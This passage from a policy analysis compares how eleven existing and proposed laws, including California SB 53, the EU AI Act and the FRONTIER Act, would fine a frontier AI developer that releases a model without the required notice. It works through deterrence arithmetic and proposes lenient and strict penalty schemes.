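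A Commission formula cannot bind the Court of Justice, which can lower or raise any fine, so a developer that appeals risks paying more. But a published formula would give the Court reasons it could check, which the Commission failed to provide in *Altice*.

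## What would existing penalty rules charge for the same missed notice?

The example developer gained $150 million by releasing its model 30 days early without telling the regulator. With a 40% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $375 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain. Fines for the same breach under existing and proposed laws would range from $1 million to $1 billion.

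Lawmakers wrote few of these rules for this situation, so this section applies each formula to the same facts. Most of the results are maximums, and an authority could charge far less. Two of the bills set minimums instead.

### One missed notice under eleven formulas

Nine of the formulas come from laws and bills covered in earlier sections. Another comes from a bipartisan House bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The bill would set civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The bill generally covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing.

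The last formula, in California's Financial Code (Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310*), has a basic maximum of $1 million. A continuing violation can cost up to $1 million a day, up to $5 million in total. If the violator made money or someone else lost money, the penalty can rise as high as that gain or loss.

The last column of the table shows the chance of a fine at which the example developer breaks even, calculated by dividing its $150 million gain by the fine. Any higher chance deters it. If the fine is smaller than the gain, the developer profits even if a fine is certain.

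| Rule | Calculation | Fine | Break-even chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One violation | $1 million | Always profits |
| US merger notification (HSR Act) | 180 days at $53,088 | $9.6 million | Always profits |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | 150 days on sale at $100,000 or more | At least $15 million | Always profits at the minimum |
| Schatz–Warner bill | 180 days at $250,000 | $45 million | Always profits |
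| California Financial Code | The developer's gain | $150 million | 100% |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | 180 days at $1 million | $180 million | 83% |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 180 days at $1 million or more | At least $180 million | 83% at the minimum |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | $300 million | 50% |
| House shutdown bill | 180 days at $2 million | $360 million | 42% |
| EU merger law | 10% of turnover | $1 billion | 15% |
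| US export controls | Twice the $500 million training cost | $1 billion | 15% |

Only the EU merger and US export formulas reach $375 million. The House shutdown bill comes close only because the notice is 180 days late.

Counting several violations would still leave penalties under the state laws far below the level needed for deterrence. SB 53 also penalises false statements about risk and breaches of a company's own safety framework, so a developer that did both and skipped its report could owe $3 million. The total could be $7 million under the New York State Senate's version, which sets a penalty of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Even the $10 million maximum that California's legislators dropped would have been less than 3% of what deterrence requires.

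Most of the daily rates would take a long time to reach $375 million. The merger rate would take more than 19 years, the Schatz–Warner rate (for which Mills is the only source) about four years, and the FRONTIER Act rate 375 days. All of these rates are below the $5 million that the developer gains from each day of the waiting period it skips. Under the House shutdown bill, a developer that filed on release day, 30 days late, would pay $60 million and keep $90 million of its gain.

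The penalty under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends on which duty the missing notice resembles. In the July text, each day that a developer breaks the reporting rules is a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty for a missing registration statement is $10,000 a day. If lawmakers treated the notice as a kind of registration, the example developer would owe $1.8 million instead of up to $180 million.

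The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) is weaker than its minimum fine suggests, because the Attorney General must warn a developer and give it seven days to comply before taking action. A developer complies by withdrawing the model and giving the National Security Agency access to it. The example developer could therefore sell its model until the warning came, withdraw it within the week and apparently pay no fine. It would then lose about $105 million by staying off the market for the bill's 21-day waiting period. With a 40% chance of a warning, the expected loss is $42 million, which leaves the developer $108 million ahead on average.

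The export formula requires a transaction, but a training run isn't bought or sold. If the early sales counted as the transaction, double their value would be $300 million, the same as the AI Act's limit. BIS reserves the doubled figure for egregious cases, so the penalty for an ordinary undisclosed violation would start at no more than $500 million, or $150 million if based on the early sales.

Actual fines are often well below the maximum. The example developer would pay less than $50 million if fined the same share of turnover as Altice, and $2.5 million if fined the same share of the daily maximum as Edwards. A $1 billion ceiling deters developers only if they believe the authority would impose a large part of it.

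### How the answer changes with the gain and the chance of a fine

Neither the $150 million gain nor the 40% chance of a fine would be known exactly in a real case. Halving the gain or doubling the chance of a fine cuts the necessary fine to $187.5 million. Doubling the gain or halving the chance raises it to $750 million. The break-even chance moves in proportion to the gain:

| Fine | Gain of $75 million | Gain of $150 million | Gain of $300 million |
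|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million (Schatz–Warner) | Always profits | Always profits | Always profits |
| $180 million (FRONTIER Act) | 42% | 83% | Always profits |
| $300 million (EU AI Act) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| $360 million (House shutdown bill) | 21% | 42% | 83% |
| $1 billion (EU merger law, US export controls) | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

If the chance of a fine were 80%, the AI Act's limit would be high enough to deter the example developer, and the FRONTIER Act would fall just short. If the chance were 20%, only the $1 billion formulas would deter it. If the gain were twice as large and the chance of a fine half as large, the necessary fine would be $1.5 billion. The eleven formulas would reach that only if the violation were unusually long or the bill had no maximum.

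The AI Act's 3% limit is therefore adequate only for models that the regulator can easily see. No plausible change in either number would change the conclusion for state maximums of $1 million.

### An honest mistake and a small laboratory

A penalty formula that is too weak for a deliberate violation can still be too harsh for an honest mistake. Suppose the example developer accidentally leaves part of its reinforcement learning out of its compute estimate and finds the error three weeks after the notice deadline. It files the notice that day, nine days before the planned release, and waits the full 30 days before releasing. It gains no head start, and the 21-day delay costs it about $105 million in sales, so no fine is needed to deter the mistake.

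The second case is a small laboratory with $20 million in turnover. It spent $10 million on training and published the model's weights without giving notice, 30 days before the law allowed. The early publication brought it $4 million in contracts and investment. If its notice is also 180 days late and its chance of a fine is also 40%, the fine must exceed $10 million for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain.

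| Rule | Honest mistake, 21 days late | Small laboratory, 180 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed to deter | None | $10 million |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Nothing |
| US merger notification | $1.1 million | $9.6 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $5.3 million | $45 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $21 million | $180 million |
| EU AI Act | Up to $300 million | Up to €15 million |
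| EU merger law | Up to $1 billion | Up to $2 million |
| US export controls | Up to $250 million | Up to $20 million |

On paper, the percentage formulas pose the greatest risk to a developer who makes an honest mistake, because they don't set a lower penalty for a short delay, so the developer has to rely on the authority's restraint. The AI Act's negligence requirement gives the developer some protection, and the European Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. BIS usually ends a self-reported case with a warning letter or no action.

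American merger law would charge nothing, because the developer filed and waited before releasing the model. The Secure A.I. Development Act works the same way. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a penalty in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in federal testing. If a late notice counted as failing to take part, the developer would owe at least $21 million for a mistake it found and corrected itself.

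Daily rates that hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in sales could destroy the small laboratory. The Schatz–Warner maximum is more than two years of its turnover, and the FRONTIER Act's is nine years. Penalties based on a percentage of turnover are too small for the laboratory. Ten per cent of its sales is only $2 million, half of what it gained. The AI Act's 3% would be $600,000 without the €15 million alternative. The merger notification rate gives almost exactly the right penalty, but only by coincidence.

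The laboratory is far below SB 53's revenue limit. It would pay nothing unless it belonged to a larger group, because the statute also counts the revenue of companies under common control, according to AGORA's copy. For the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a "large" developer as one that has both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in past spending on AI development. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned almost nothing would not count as large. It would still owe up to $1 million a day for missing a transparency report, because that duty covers developers of every size. The threshold in these American laws and bills is 10^26 operations, and a $10 million training run would probably fall below it.

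The Secure A.I. Development Act lets a developer avoid the fine by withdrawing its model, but the laboratory can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Its fine would be at least $15 million for 150 days. The fine would keep growing until the National Security Agency gave the laboratory security guidance, and the agency controls when that happens. Because the fine applies to a model "controlled by that person", the laboratory could argue that it no longer controls copies on other people's computers. If a court agreed, publishing the weights would stop the fine from growing, which would reward the kind of release that is hardest for a regulator to undo.

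### Two versions of a complete scheme

No existing law has every feature of a good penalty, but most of those features exist somewhere. The Financial Code ties the penalty to the gain from the violation, and merger law adds a daily amount. BIS raises penalties for companies that stay silent and lowers them for those that come forward. EU law sets the maximum by company size.

The two versions below combine these parts. The lenient one suits a law that covers only models sold to the public and is enforced by a regulator with enough staff to notice them. The strict one suits a law that also covers training runs and models used only in-house, which outsiders can't see.

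| Part | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of a fine | 50% | 25% |
| Base | 2 times the gain | 4 times the gain |
| Daily accrual after release, for at most 100 days | 0.25% of the gain | 0.5% of the gain |
| Knowing concealment | Base × 1.5 | Base × 1.5 |
| Coming forward before the regulator asks | Pay only the gain and the daily accrual | Same |
| Floor | None for a careful mistake; otherwise the gain | The gain, even for a careful mistake |
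| Ceiling | 5% of turnover or $15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of turnover or 3 times the training cost, whichever is higher |
| Orders | File the notice; testing while the model stays on sale | File the notice; 30-day suspension, with the lost sales deducted from the fine |

Each base is the gain divided by the assumed chance of a fine. The discount follows the EPA's approach of waiving everything above the gain. With these rules, the example developer and the small laboratory would pay the following:

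| Case | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Example developer hides the missed notice; regulator finds it 150 days after release | $487.5 million | $975 million |
| Same timing, but the developer was careless and hid nothing | $337.5 million | $675 million |
| Developer comes forward 150 days after release | $187.5 million | $225 million |
| Developer comes forward on release day | $150 million | $150 million |
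| Honest mistake, filed 21 days late, followed by the full wait | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small laboratory hides the missed notice; regulator finds it 150 days after release | $13 million | $26 million |
| Small laboratory comes forward 150 days after release | $5 million | $6 million |

A developer caught hiding the missed notice would pay $975 million under the strict version and $487.5 million under the lenient one. Its average loss is about $244 million under both, because the strict version assumes a one-in-four chance of being caught and the lenient version assumes one in two. People who prefer different versions may be equally angry at developers and disagree only about how many missed notices a regulator would find.

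If a legislature picks the lenient version but the true chance of detection is 25%, hiding the missed notice costs the developer $122 million on average and leaves it $28 million ahead. If the legislature picks the strict version but the true chance is 50%, the developer loses $488 million on average and has no reason to hide the missed notice. The strict version then overcharges only developers that were careless or that the regulator fined by mistake, which is tolerable if the legislature has first settled the rules for counting compute.

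Current law allows neither version, because even the lenient fine for carelessness exceeds the AI Act's $300 million limit for the example developer. At that limit, staying silent would cost the developer no more than coming forward, even with a 50% chance of a fine, so it would have no financial reason to report itself. The European Union could raise the limit to 5% of turnover for a developer that knowingly hides a missed notice and keep it at 3% for everyone else.

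The strict ceiling is three times the training cost because twice the cost would not deter the small laboratory. Its maximum fine would then be $20 million, and staying silent would cost it $5 million on average, less than the $6 million for coming forward. Even the higher ceiling fails if the laboratory can't pay the full fine. With $15 million in total, it would risk an average of $3.75 million, less than its $4 million gain. Since its weights are already public, the regulator's best remaining option would be to order it to report its later training runs in advance.

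An order also needs its own penalty, and the bills' penalties are more realistic here. Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day under the July version of the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million a day under the House shutdown bill. Both maximums exceed the example developer's $5 million daily gain, and a regulator can easily see whether a model is still on sale. A fixed rate could be too low for a more popular model, so a law could instead charge twice the model's daily sales.

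The FRONTIER Act's orders also have safeguards that the June 2026 order against Anthropic lacked. A provisional order expires after 45 days, and each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing where the government must justify the order. But these orders require an imminent catastrophic risk, so a missed notice alone would not justify one.

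### What the regulator would have to guess

Some of the inputs are facts that a regulator can check by looking up a company's turnover, reading the training cost in its accounts and counting the days. The daily accrual doesn't need to be precise, because it only has to exceed the interest a developer earns by keeping the money. At 10% a year, interest on $150 million is about $41,000 a day, well below the lenient accrual of $375,000 a day.

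The regulator can see how much the model sold in its first 30 days, but to calculate the gain it has to estimate how many of those customers would have signed up a month later anyway. A low estimate undermines the discount as well as the fine. If the regulator put the gain at $120 million, the example developer could release early, confess the same day and keep $30 million.

The regulator can add a margin to what a developer pays for coming forward, but if the margin is too large, staying silent becomes cheaper. Coming forward 150 days after release costs $56 million less than staying silent under the lenient version and $19 million less under the strict one. The margin can therefore be at most about 37% of the gain under the lenient version and about 12% under the strict one.

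The chance of a fine is much harder to estimate, because the regulator never sees the violations it misses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two separate catches, and a regulator can use the same method. Suppose it learns of six unreported training runs from cloud records and five from whistleblowers, with three runs on both lists. If the two sources are independent, the total is about 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, of which the regulator has found eight. If it fines the developer in 80% of the cases it finds, the chance of a fine is 80% × 80% = 64%.

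That method fails for the runs that matter most, because neither source records a well-hidden run, so the estimate is too low. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator may also never collect enough cases to compare. It would have to choose a figure at first, and should publish it so that developers and courts can challenge it.

The regulator would also be guessing how far concealment lowers the chance of a fine. The multiplier of 1.5 offsets concealment that cuts the chance by a third, such as from 50% to 33% or from 25% to 17%. If hiding a training run well halves the chance, the multiplier should be 2, and the strict fine on the example developer would rise to $1.275 billion, or 12.75% of a year's sales.
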